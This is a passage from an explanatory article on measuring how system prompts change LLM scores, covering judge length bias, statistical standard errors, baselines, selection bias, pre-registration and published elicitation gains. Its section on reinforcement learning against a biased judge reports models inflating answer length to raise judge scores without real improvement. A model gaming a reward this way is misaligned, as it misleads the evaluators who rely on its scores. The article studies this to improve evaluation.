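Suppose two answers are equally good, so the first and last terms are zero. If φ is 1 and the tested answer is longer by one standard deviation, the length term is tanh(1) = 0.76 and the predicted win rate is σ(0.76), or 68%. Removing the length term lowers the predicted win rate to σ(0), or 50%.

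Dubois and colleagues tested how easily a prompt could change the score by running the same models with no special request, with "Answer with as much detail as possible", and with a request to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information. The table shows some of the win rates, in percent, against GPT-4 Turbo's standard answers.

| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: corrected | Standard: raw | Standard: corrected | Detailed: raw | Detailed: corrected |
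|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |

Adding one sentence that asked for detail raised GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate by 14.3 points, but correcting for length cut that gain to 1.6. Mixtral's gain of 6.3 points became a loss of 0.5. Claude 2.1's gain fell from 8.7 points to 5.0, and what remained was either because its detailed answers were better or because the correction didn't remove all of the bias toward longer answers. GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers still scored 8.1 points below its standard ones after correction, so they may have left out something useful.

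The correction also made AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models more like the ranking in Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models' answers. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence for an improvement is only moderate (*p* = 0.07). Chatbot Arena voters also like long answers, so closer agreement with them doesn't show that the corrected judge is free of length bias.

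The method is less reliable for testing a prompt that makes almost every answer longer than the baseline's. It estimates φ from instructions on which a model's answers were relatively long or short. Such a prompt leaves few pairs of equal length, so the corrected score is an extrapolation.

People can also game the length correction. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the losses to the answers' short length, so the correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. They then added a small penalty on large values of φ, so that the regression attributes bad results to the model first. This lowered the manipulated score to 12.2% and hardly affected unmanipulated entries.

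### Style control in arena rankings

Chatbot Arena adopted a similar correction for human votes. Its rankings come from a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength β so that the gap between two strengths predicts how often one beats the other. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added terms for style:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\sigma\big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma^{\top}z\big)$$

The list *z* contains the differences between the two answers in length and in their numbers of headers, bold passages and lists, and γ contains the weight of each difference. LMSYS fits β and γ together, then ranks the models by β alone.

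The length difference is divided by the answers' combined length, (ℓ_A − ℓ_B)/(ℓ_A + ℓ_B), and then rescaled. Before rescaling, answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The weight on length is the same for every model in the ranking, unlike AlpacaEval's φ, which is specific to one model.

Length had by far the largest weight, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists and even less for headers and bold text. Controlling for all four features moved GPT-4o mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th. In Scale AI's ranking a year later, controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1st to 4th and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 5th to 10th. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues describe how the Arena team has since added emoji and emotional tone to the list of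 features.

LLM-judged tests now use this kind of correction as well. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with a method meant to improve its answers without making them too long. On the hard prompts of the Arena-Hard-v2 benchmark, the model scored 20.40 with standard scoring and 17.30 with length control. Both scores use the same answers and judge verdicts, so the whole difference comes from the correction.

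Some judges score each answer separately instead of choosing between two. For these, *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation* (2025) fits an ordinary regression of the score on the model, the method and the length, then removes the length effect. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* does something similar for reward models by estimating the average score of answers of about the same length and subtracting it, so an answer gets credit only for scoring above others of similar length. This raised the performance of 33 reward models by an average of 3.11 points on a test of whether they score the better answer higher, which is good evidence that uncorrected scores contain a lot of bias, at least in reward models.

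### Removing the length difference before judging

An evaluator can also avoid the statistics by showing the judge answers of similar length. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* proposes a test of this kind, AdapAlpaca. To compare two system prompts this way, an evaluator could:

1. Generate several answers to each question under each prompt.
2. Pair answers to the same question whose lengths differ by less than, say, 10%.
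3. Have the judge compare each pair in both orders.
4. Average the results, and report how many questions had no matching pair.

The second step is the weak one because, if only one prompt asks for detail, the matching pairs will tend to combine that prompt's shortest answers with the other prompt's longest ones, and neither set is typical of its prompt.

A looser version keeps all the pairs, splits them by whether the tested answer is longer or shorter than the baseline's, and averages the two groups' win rates. If a detailed prompt wins 70% of the pairs where its answer is longer and 40% of those where it is shorter, its balanced win rate is 55%. But if only five of its 100 answers are shorter, half of the score depends on those five. Dubois and colleagues found this method more sensitive than their own to requests for brevity or detail, and much easier to game by truncating answers.

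A fixed output budget sets the same length limit in both prompts, for example 150 words. Any extra background then has to replace something else, so the test shows which prompt uses the space better. The evaluator still has to count the words, because models often miss their limits. The bigger drawback is that the budget removes any benefit a prompt gets from making the model write more, so the result may be a poor guide to how the prompt performs in a product without a limit.

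### Checklists and penalties

If the evaluator writes a rubric of separate facts before reading any answers, padding earns no points. The long but vague tyre answer, for example, met none of the four criteria for depth. The evaluator can also use a rubric to score each quality separately. In Xiao and colleagues' test of expert personas, separate scores showed that depth rose while clarity fell, which a single preference vote would have hidden.

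Longer answers can still score higher when judges use a rubric. An answer that mentions everything will match more rubric items than a selective one, and LLM judges often give credit for vague mentions. Evaluators therefore usually need to deduct points for errors and irrelevant material, or report factual precision alongside the rubric score.

The crudest correction is a length penalty, which lowers the score as the answer grows, for instance by dividing the win rate by a function of the average length difference. It did surprisingly well in Dubois and colleagues' tests. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.96 with Chatbot Arena, compared with 0.98 for the regression, and it was harder to game by truncation. But someone has to decide how heavily to penalize extra length, and the right penalty for an essay is probably wrong for a repair guide.

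### What happens when a model trains on a biased judge

A prompt writer who keeps whatever the judge prefers is optimizing against the judge's bias, though slowly. Reinforcement learning does the same thing much faster, so it gives a good idea of how far the inflation can go. Chang and colleagues trained small models to write procedures, using as the reward their judge's verdict on whether a procedure has a critical failure. The main runs also rewarded an answer for staying near the length of the web version. If *r* is the answer's length divided by the reference's, this reward was

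$$R(r)=\begin{cases}1 & |r-1|\le 0.2\\[2pt] \exp\!\Big(-5\cdot\dfrac{|r-1|-0.2}{0.8}\Big) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An answer could be up to 20% longer or shorter than the reference without losing any of the length reward. An answer 1.53 times the reference length would get a length reward of only 0.13. The table compares these runs with preliminary ones that had no length reward.

| Model | Score before training | Score with length reward | Score without | Length with (× reference) | Length without (× reference) |
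|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 30.3 | 43.5 | 54.4 | 1.01 | 1.34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.5 | 48.6 | 67.0 | 1.00 | 1.53 |

Without the length reward, the apparent gain was 24 points instead of 13 for the smaller model and 28 instead of 10 for the larger one. Qwen3-8B's 67.0 would put it about level with GPT-5, which scored 68.0 with the same judge, but a model with 8 billion parameters probably hadn't really become that good at writing procedures.

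Some of the extra gain could still be real, because missing times and quantities are among the most common critical failures, and "for 15 minutes" adds only three words. But Chang and colleagues also found that rewriting a procedure in more words could raise its score, even though they tried not to add information. Some bias remained even though the benchmark fixed the number of steps and limited each step to one sentence. For procedures on the same topic with the same number of steps and materials, each extra 10 percentage points of length relative to the reference was associated with roughly 10% to 20% higher odds of passing.

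This experiment shows that asking a judge to look for specific faults, instead of choosing between two answers, doesn't by itself protect a test from length bias.

### When the extra length is what the user needed

All of these corrections face the objection that answers are sometimes longer because they are better. LMSYS acknowledges that its data can't rule this out. For example, explaining the reasoning behind an answer makes the answer both longer and more useful. *One Bias After Another* (2026) notes that earlier attempts to remove length bias from reward models often overcorrected, and it sets a narrower goal than making judges ignore length altogether. Length should make no difference when correctness is the same, so that wordiness alone never makes a wrong answer win.

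The tyre repair shows how a correction for length can go wrong. Compare the earlier 46-word answer with this 28-word one: "Pull the tube out of the tyre and pump it up to find the hole. Sand around it, spread glue and press a patch on. Refit, then inflate." A beginner who follows the shorter answer will press the patch into wet glue, and the patch will peel off. The longer answer's 18 extra words include the 5-minute wait that makes the patch hold.

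Suppose a judge prefers the longer answer 80% of the time, and a regression over many other pairs has found that this much extra length is worth 0.4 on the scale inside σ. The correction lowers the win rate to

$$\sigma\!\Big(\ln\frac{0.80}{0.20}-0.4\Big)=\sigma(0.99)\approx 73\%$$

The regression subtracts the average effect of length, so it would subtract the same 0.4 if the 18 words were filler such as "being careful not to damage anything". If the judge chose the longer answer only because of the drying time, the correction has removed a real improvement from the score.

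Judges can recognize needed detail when the difference is plain. Soumik also made 25 pairs in which the shorter answer was a truncated copy of the longer one. All five judges preferred the complete answer in 88% to 100% of these pairs. Two of them, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, had shown no preference for padding, so they could evidently tell needed content from padding, at least in cases this obvious. A length correction may do more harm than good with judges like these two.

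Legal work is a harder case because a good analysis often needs exceptions and alternative readings, which add length. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, had Claude Opus 4.6 carry out 30 realistic legal tasks under three versions of a system prompt. The versions set the standard for six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and completeness, at "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". Practicing lawyers compared the results in pairs and preferred the one written to the higher standard 66.9% of the time. Those documents also tended to be longer.

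To measure the effect of length, Yang and colleagues regenerated the lower-standard documents to be the longer ones, and had returning lawyers judge 300 of these reversed pairs. They estimate that about 66% of the preference above chance was associated with length. This assumes that being longer helps the better document as much as being shorter hurts it. If the same share applies to the overall result, length accounts for about 11 of the 17 points above 50%, leaving about 6.

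The more demanding prompt is probably worth between 6 and 17 points to these lawyers. The higher figure treats every extra paragraph as useful, while the lower one excludes any benefit that came with length. Yang and colleagues say the 66% isn't necessarily bias, since careful legal work may need more words.

When lawyers scored the documents against checklists written by legal experts, the higher-standard document got more points 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half, which is only slightly above the 50% expected by chance. About three-quarters of the comparisons on single criteria were ties. These results don't settle whether most of the added text was of little use or was useful in ways the checklists didn't cover.

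When GPT-5.4 applied the same checklists, the higher-standard documents earned more points for required content. They also lost more points for faults such as made-up or irrelevant material, and these deductions offset the gains.

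## Measuring a gain against a baseline

Even after correcting for length, an evaluator can measure a false improvement by chance. Suppose the evaluator gives a model 100 questions about bicycle repair and checks whether each answer would work. The detailed mechanic prompt produces 68 passing answers, and the product's default prompt produces 60. The new prompt seems to raise the pass rate by 8 percentage points, but another 100 questions might have put the gain at 2 points or 14. A different comparison prompt could also have changed the result.

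### The gain and its standard error

The elicitation gain is the average difference between two scores on the same task. If task *i* scores *s*ᵢ(*p*) under the tested prompt *p* and *s*ᵢ(*b*) under the baseline *b*, then over *n* tasks

$$d_i=s_i(p)-s_i(b),\qquad \text{gain}=\bar d=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}d_i,\qquad \text{SE}=\frac{\text{sd}(d)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

SE is the standard error, the typical size of the error from testing only *n* tasks. A range of two standard errors on either side of the measured gain contains the true gain about 95% of the time.

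In the example, suppose 14 questions pass only with the mechanic prompt and 6 pass only with the default. The other 80 have the same result under both prompts, so their difference is zero. The standard deviation of the differences is 0.44, which makes the standard error 4.4 points and the 95% range about −1 to 17. Because that range includes zero, the evaluator can't rule out that the prompt makes no difference.

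If the evaluator had used different questions for each prompt, the standard error would have been 6.8 points, because one prompt might have got easier questions. Even with the same questions, an evaluator would need about 600 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 5 points, if the score differences varied as much as they did here.

A model can also answer the same question differently each time. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that this happens even at temperature zero, a setting meant to make the model always choose the likeliest token. The evaluator can reduce this noise by collecting *K* answers to each question under each prompt and averaging their scores. Then

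$$\text{SE}^2=\frac{1}{n}\left(\tau^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{K}\right)$$

Here τ² measures how much the true gain varies between tasks, and σ² measures the randomness in the answers. In the example, the two add up to about 0.194. If τ² is 0.05, collecting five answers per question instead of one lowers the standard error from 4.4 points to 2.8, but no number of repeats can lower it below 2.2. Asking 500 different questions once each requires the same number of answers and lowers it to 2.0, so new questions are better than repeats when the evaluator can get them.

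The right standard error also depends on the claim. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of questions the test represents. It warns that common ways of reporting results confuse the two. If the evaluator only wants to know the gain on these 100 questions, τ² drops out of the formula, and five answers per question give a standard error of 1.7 points. But a claim that the prompt improves repair advice in general also covers untested questions, so the larger standard error of 2.8 points applies.

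These formulas only cover random error. If a judge favours long answers, adding tasks will make the wrong gain look more precise.

### What each baseline isolates

The same prompt can have a large or small gain depending on the baseline. The scores below are invented, but the pattern is realistic. The mechanic prompt scores 68% in every row.

| Baseline | Baseline score | Gain | What the gain measures |
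|---|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 58% | 10 | The whole effect of adding the prompt |
| Product default | 60% | 8 | What users would gain from the change |
| Neutral prompt of equal length | 61% | 7 | The effect of what the prompt asks for, without the effect of extra text |
| Irrelevant persona | 55% | 13 | The effect of the right expertise over the wrong one |
| Well-tuned prompt | 67% | 1 | What this prompt adds to a serious earlier effort |

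Running the model without a system prompt seems the most natural baseline, but the developer or the chat template may still add hidden text. The evaluator should record the full input where possible, and otherwise describe the condition as "no system prompt added by us".

A product's default prompt is the best baseline for deciding whether to change the product. It is a poor baseline for general claims about expert personas or numbered steps, because it may already ask for some of the same things.

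A neutral prompt as long as the mechanic prompt could give the repair shop's address and opening hours but no instructions about how to answer. If it raises the score as much, the instructions didn't cause the gain. Similarly, two models in Hu and colleagues' study did as well on average with random personas as with matching ones.

An irrelevant persona, such as "You are an experienced pastry chef", keeps the claim of expertise but changes the field. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that irrelevant details can sharply lower accuracy, so a gain over this baseline may mostly reflect the harm done by the irrelevant persona. In the table, the chef persona scores 3 points below no prompt, so 3 points of the mechanic persona's gain over the chef come from the chef persona lowering the score.

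A well-tuned prompt is the hardest baseline to beat and the one researchers most often neglect. If a researcher spends a week on a new prompt and five minutes on the old one, part of the gain comes from the extra work rather than the new idea. In a fair comparison, researchers revise both prompts the same number of times on the same practice tasks. They also check that the baseline's answers are read correctly, a check that Khan and colleagues' test of expert roles probably needed.

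An evaluator can separate more of these effects by using two baselines. For a study of why a prompt works, suitable baselines would be no prompt and a neutral prompt. A company choosing a prompt would learn more by comparing it with the company's current default and a well-tuned alternative.

### Picking the best of twenty prompts

Prompt writers usually try many versions and keep the one with the highest score. This exaggerates the gain, even if each test is fair.

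Suppose a developer writes 20 prompts that are all equally good, with a true score of 60%. Each prompt gets its own set of 100 tasks. The standard error of each score is

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times 0.4}{100}}\approx 4.9\text{ points}$$

Some prompts will score higher than others by chance. The highest of 20 random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring prompt should score about 60 + 1.87 × 4.9 ≈ 69%. It will score about 60% on new tasks, because the developer's apparent 9-point improvement came from luck.

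Using the same 100 tasks for every prompt helps. An unusually easy set then raises all the scores together, which doesn't help any one prompt win. If the scores of any two prompts have a correlation of ρ, the expected exaggeration is

$$\text{exaggeration}=a_m\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

where *a*ₘ is the average maximum of *m* standard normal draws. The table shows the result for different numbers of equally good prompts.

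| Prompts tried | Separate tasks | Shared tasks, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 points | 2.0 points |
| 5 | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 5.3 |
| 20 | 9.1 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 12.3 | 8.7 |

Even with shared tasks, the best of 20 prompts looks about 6.5 points better than it is. Most of this exaggeration comes from the first few prompts, so a developer who tries only five will also tend to overestimate the best one.

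Searching is still worthwhile when the prompts differ in true quality. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of 3 points around 60%. If every prompt is tested on the same tasks, the random part of each score has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. The winner will then score about 8.6 points above the average prompt, but on average only 3.7 points (43%) of that lead will be real.

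The same problem arises when an evaluator tries several judges, scoring rules or subsets of tasks and reports the combination with the largest gain. The usual solution is to choose the prompt using one set of tasks and measure the gain on another.

### Running the experiment

A structured protocol from the UK's AI Security Institute includes a checklist for elicitation experiments. The scientific part of the checklist covers choosing a suitable baseline and a specific type of analysis, running a pilot study, and preventing data leakage, in which information from the test tasks is used to improve the prompt. The International Network's guidance adds practical detail. Together, they suggest the following order for testing the mechanic prompt.

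The pilot comes first, and its scores don't count towards the gain. The International Network suggests using two to five tasks, which is enough to find a scoring program that misses correct answers or a token limit that cuts off the last step. It also recommends comparing early results with published scores, because some providers serve a degraded version of a model.

The evaluator then improves the prompt on a development set. The AI Security Institute's checklist calls for fixing egregious failures and trying every prompting technique that could improve performance, including step-by-step reasoning. The evaluator should record each revision, the reason for it, and how the score changed, so that readers can tell how many attempts the final prompt took.

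The International Network suggests starting with 70% to 80% of the tasks for development and 20% to 30% for the final test, though it says the absolute numbers matter more. This split can leave too few test tasks to measure a small gain. With 200 repair questions, a 25% share leaves 50 for the test. If the differences varied as much as in the earlier example, their average would have a standard error of about 6 points. An evaluator with only a few versions to compare would do better to reserve most of the questions for the test.

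Next, the evaluator freezes the prompt by saving the exact text of the tested prompt and the baseline, along with the model version, provider, reasoning effort, token limit and scoring instructions. If someone improves the prompt after seeing the test results, the test set has become another development set, and the evaluator needs a new test set.

The test questions have to differ in content from the questions used to develop the prompt. If one set includes a question about fixing a puncture and the other includes one about mending a leaking inner tube, a prompt that mentions the drying time of glue will do well on both. Keeping all the puncture questions in the same set avoids this. An evaluator can also develop the prompt on tyre questions and test it on brake questions. This test is harder but often more useful, because it shows whether the gain carries over to other repairs.

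Both prompts should get the same number of repeated samples, and the evaluator should decide in advance how to combine the scores. Averaging them estimates how well a typical answer does. Counting a task as passed if any of five answers is right can give a much higher score. A model that gets a question right 30% of the time would then pass it 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵), although a user who asks once still has a 30% chance of getting a right answer.

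The experiment should also include several models, because the AI Security Institute finds current elicitation methods "poorly transferable across models and tasks". The results should list each model's gain separately. If a prompt raises one model's score by 10 points and lowers another's by 10, the average gain is zero even though both scores changed.

According to the International Network, scoring should always be comparable across models, but evaluators may need to write a different prompt for each model to get its best performance. This approach measures the models rather than the effect of one prompt, and it is fair only if every model gets similar tuning effort.

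Finally, the evaluator reports the result even if the prompt didn't help. Researchers at the AI Security Institute report both positive and negative results, partly so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. Selective reporting also exaggerates the gain, as picking the best prompt does. If 20 teams each test a useless prompt at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one finds a significant difference, and that team is the most likely to publish.

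A null result should also include its standard error. The 8-point gain at the start of this section wasn't statistically significant, but the data were compatible with a gain of 15 points, so reporting only "we found no significant gain" would be true but misleading. If the standard error were half a point, a gain near zero would be good evidence that the prompt isn't worth using.

### Registering the plan in advance

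Readers can't usually check whether an evaluator chose the baseline or the scoring rule after seeing the results. Medicine and psychology have dealt with this problem through pre-registration, in which researchers deposit a dated plan before collecting data. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, propose a version for AI evaluations. It has six phases:

1. State the purpose of the evaluation and what would count as success.
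2. Choose the methods and specify the analysis.
3. Write a project plan and register everything so far in a time-stamped repository.
4. Run pilots, record any changes they require, and collect the full data.
5. Carry out the planned analysis, and investigate unexpected patterns.
6. Draw conclusions, explain every departure from the plan, and file the final report alongside the original.

The registration can be private at first, which matters for companies that don't want to reveal their plans. Carro and colleagues prefer public registration or outside review where possible, because an evaluator could otherwise finish the study and then register a plan that fits the results. Outside review makes this harder because reviewers may ask for changes to a study that has supposedly not started.

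A prompt experiment doesn't fit this order perfectly, because the final prompt doesn't exist until development ends. One solution is to register twice. The first registration would fix the baseline, the division of the tasks, the maximum number of revisions and the analysis. The second, made before the test, would add the frozen prompt.

Critics of pre-registration say that it takes too much work at the start and prevents exploration. Carro and colleagues reply that evaluators have to do much of the work anyway, and that planning can reveal in time that there are too few tasks for the intended analysis. Evaluators may still explore or change the plan as long as they say so, which answers the objection about exploration fairly well. The objection about work is stronger for a developer who revises a prompt every week, and Carro and colleagues accept that the protocol doesn't suit very short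 timelines or established routine tests.

The evidence that pre-registration reduces false positives comes from other sciences. Carro and colleagues show how the protocol would apply to six AI evaluations, but five are reconstructions of existing studies and the sixth is hypothetical. They haven't tested whether pre-registered AI evaluations give more reliable results. Still, pre-registration takes little effort compared with running a large evaluation, and it directly addresses the problem of researchers choosing a favourable baseline after seeing the results.

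### Do trivial wording changes matter?

Measuring a gain would be much harder if scores depended on tiny changes to the prompt. An evaluator might credit the word "mechanic" with an improvement that a different line break would also have produced. Many studies have reported this kind of sensitivity. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces a dataset of slightly altered prompts and tests whether a program can predict which versions will get a correct answer.

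Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that faulty scoring causes much of the apparent sensitivity to prompt wording. They wrote 12 versions of the instructions for each of six benchmarks and tested seven models, including Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They scored the answers with traditional automatic methods and with an LLM judge that compared each written answer with the correct one.

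The biggest difference came from Gemma-2-9B on a set of school science questions. With the traditional method, which compared the probabilities the model gave to each answer option, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 versions, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was only 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judge's scores, which is impossible with such a small standard deviation and is probably a slip for 1.7.)

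The ranking of models also became more stable, with the average rank correlation between pairs of prompt versions rising from 0.30 to 0.92 for the four open models. On maths problems, where the traditional program could recognise equivalent expressions such as 1/2 and 0.5, the rankings were already stable and the judge made almost no difference. This is good evidence that the problem was that particular scoring method rather than automatic scoring in general.

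Hua and colleagues traced some collapses to scoring, and Llama's collapse on social science questions in Hu and colleagues' persona tests looks very much like them. Those tests also relied on option probabilities, so the finding adds to the doubts about that result, although Hua and colleagues didn't test personas.

Wording still changes individual answers. People checked 300 questions, each answered under all 12 versions. For 27% of them, the answer was correct under some versions and wrong under others. On very hard science questions, the figure was 48%. These changes mostly cancel out in the average, but they add noise to any comparison of two prompts on a small number of tasks.

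The 12 versions also asked for the same thing in different words. A system prompt that demands reasons, exact pressures and common mistakes asks for something new, so these results don't suggest that it will have no effect. Some tasks also seem to be sensitive to wording in ways that scoring errors can't explain. Zhan and colleagues' exact word counts are an example, because a program can score them by counting words, without interpreting the answer.

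As a simple precaution, an evaluator can write three or four paraphrases of both the tested prompt and the baseline. A gain that appears with every pair probably comes from what the prompt asks for, but if it appears with only one, the evaluator should check the scoring before looking for an explanation in the model.

### Gains that evaluators have measured

Published gains range from a few points to more than 50, but the largest ones usually come from changing more than the prompt.

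In 2024, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested versions of GPT-4 from different stages of OpenAI's post-training in the same simple agent, a program that lets a model run commands and see the results. The raw model completed about 5% of the 195 tasks, which included repairing servers and answering research questions. The version from June 2023 completed about 30%. METR puts the gain at 26 percentage points. The experiment is mainly of historical interest because it used GPT-4.

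METR then tried to improve the agent with OpenAI's chat format, extra tools, revised prompts and a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step. Together, these changes added another 8 points, which wasn't statistically significant. Two agents built on popular open-source software did noticeably worse than METR's simple one with the same model, so extra components can also lower performance.

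Neither figure isolates the effect of a prompt. The 26-point gain measures the effect of training, which changes the model itself, and it might have been smaller if METR had spent more than a day or two on prompting the raw model. The 8-point gain measures the effect of a package of changes that included the revised prompts.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected realistic work tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a slide presentation. Professionals compared GPT-5's work with a human expert's without being told which was which. GPT-5 often lost because of obvious formatting errors, so the researchers wrote a long prompt to prevent them. The prompt required the model to convert its documents to images, inspect every page, avoid certain special characters and keep the accompanying message to four sentences.

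The model mostly followed the prompt. It inspected images of its own work in 97% of runs, up from 15%. Black squares, which had appeared in more than half of its PDFs, disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. Its win rate against the human experts rose by 5 percentage points.

Patwardhan and colleagues credit the 5-point gain to prompting. But they also let the model download material from the internet and had GPT-5 choose the best of four attempts, which they describe as part of the same effort. These additions may account for some of the gain. The changes in formatting are easier to attribute to the prompt, since it listed the faults and included instructions for finding them.

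The researchers wrote the prompt after studying GPT-5's failures on the benchmark and don't describe a separate test set. They say the prompt applies to this kind of work in general and isn't fitted to any one question, which is plausible for advice about unreadable characters. Chance is a bigger concern, because the public part of the benchmark has only 220 tasks. If the paired differences had a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error would be 2.7 points, and a gain of 5 points would be slightly less than two standard errors.

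Length bias is an unlikely explanation for the gain, because the prompt told the model to avoid unnecessary words. But some of the gain may come from the extra computation that the checks required. That matters to a company that wants better slides only because computation costs money, but a researcher who wants to know what the wording contributed would benefit from a baseline prompt that simply tells the model to spend the same effort checking its work.

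Patwardhan and colleagues also tested the reverse, shortening the task requests to 42% of their original length by removing details such as where to find data, how to approach the problem and what format to use. GPT-5 did worse, which is further evidence that specific content in a prompt matters. However, the cuts removed information as well as instructions, and they were made to the user's message rather than the system prompt.

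ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the model has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes scores for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra of 70.3% with the standard test setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. The model is the same in both cases, but the 29.7-point gap is not necessarily the result of better prompting.

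The adapted setup mainly gives the model a better memory, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an account of the previous version's results by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so the model can keep using its earlier work. The table shows GPT-6 Astra's scores at four levels of reasoning effort.

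| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

The gain from the adapted setup ranges from 36 to 60 points, depending on the reasoning effort. The headline scores for this model, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels, so the difference between them reflects the change in effort as well as the change in setup. At maximum effort, the adapted setup also cost less, at about $17,300 compared with $26,100 for the standard one.

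OpenAI had seen a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the tripled score to retaining reasoning and turning on compaction. OpenAI has an interest in reporting the higher score, but ARC Prize's own results for the next model support its explanation.

The right baseline depends on the purpose. The standard setup is better for comparing different companies' models because it gives them all the same kind of memory. The adapted setup is closer to what a developer can get from OpenAI's models in practice. Neither comparison isolates the effect of a prompt's wording. To do that, an evaluator would have to keep the memory settings and reasoning effort fixed and change only the text. The adapted setup would be poorly suited to this test with GPT-6 Astra, because the model already scores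 above 98% there and even a much better prompt could add less than 2 points.

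## What a gain from prompting shows about a model's ability

Evaluators often treat a gain from prompting as evidence about the model as well as the prompt. If the mechanic prompt raises the share of working repair answers from 60% to 68%, it is natural to conclude that the model could have done better all along. That conclusion rests on three premises:

1. The model succeeds under the new prompt.
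2. The prompt didn't supply the answer.
3. The score measures success at the task.

A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so if all three premises are true, the baseline score understated the model's ability, but any of the premises can be false.

### Lucky successes

A model can succeed by luck, especially if the evaluator tries many prompts. A model that guesses at random on a question with four options has a 99.7% chance of answering correctly under at least one of 20 prompts.

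*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) deals with luck by defining ability as a probability. If *P*(*q*) is the chance that the model answers question *q* correctly, then

$$\begin{cases}P(q)\le\epsilon & \text{the model can't answer } q\\ \epsilon<P(q)<\delta & \text{the model sometimes answers } q\\ P(q)\ge\delta & \text{the model can reliably answer } q\end{cases}$$

Here ε is practically zero, and δ is the success rate that counts as reliable. The paper is about training, but the definition also works for prompts. If δ is 0.8, a prompt that raises the chance of a right answer from 10% to 40% makes a real difference but doesn't show that the model can do the task reliably.

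In the bicycle repair test, the model passed 54 of the 100 questions under both prompts, 14 only with the mechanic prompt and 6 only with the default. Some of the 20 passes that came under only one prompt were probably luck, so the model may not be able to answer all 74 questions it passed at least once. The evaluator could check by asking each of those 20 questions several more times under the prompt that worked.

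### Answers that came from the prompt

If a prompt states the glue's drying time, a correct answer doesn't show whether the model already knew it. Prompts often supply only part of the answer. For example, the prompts that raised GPT-5.6-Terra's proof score included a strategy, but the model still had to carry it out.

*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper on models that process images as well as text, uses separate scores for these situations. If a task *X* depends on some earlier piece of knowledge or reasoning, the model's score is

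$$\text{Cap}(X;a)=P(\text{success at }X\mid \text{the evaluator sets the earlier piece to }a)$$

An evaluator can give the model no extra information, a correct fact or a false one. Suppose a model writes working instructions for a tyre repair 60% of the time with no help, 90% when the prompt gives the correct drying time, and 30% when it gives a wrong one. The 90% result shows that the model can write working instructions when given the correct drying time, but it isn't evidence that the model could have supplied that time itself. The 30% result suggests that the model often uses whatever drying time the prompt gives.

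An evaluator can check whether a prompt supplied the answer by removing the prompt's facts and keeping its instructions. For example, the instruction "State the glue's drying time" doesn't give the time, so a correct time in the answer must come from the model. Finalizing the prompt before anyone sees the test questions also helps, although the prompt could still contain general facts that happen to answer many of them.

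### Scores that measure something else

A gain that comes from a judge's length bias is no evidence of ability.

A scoring error can also make the baseline understate a model's ability. This probably happened when an expert role seemed to raise Gemma 3 12B's algebra score by 44 points. If so, the model didn't need the role to do algebra, and fixing the scoring program would have shown the same ability with the original prompt.

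### Why the best score is a lower bound

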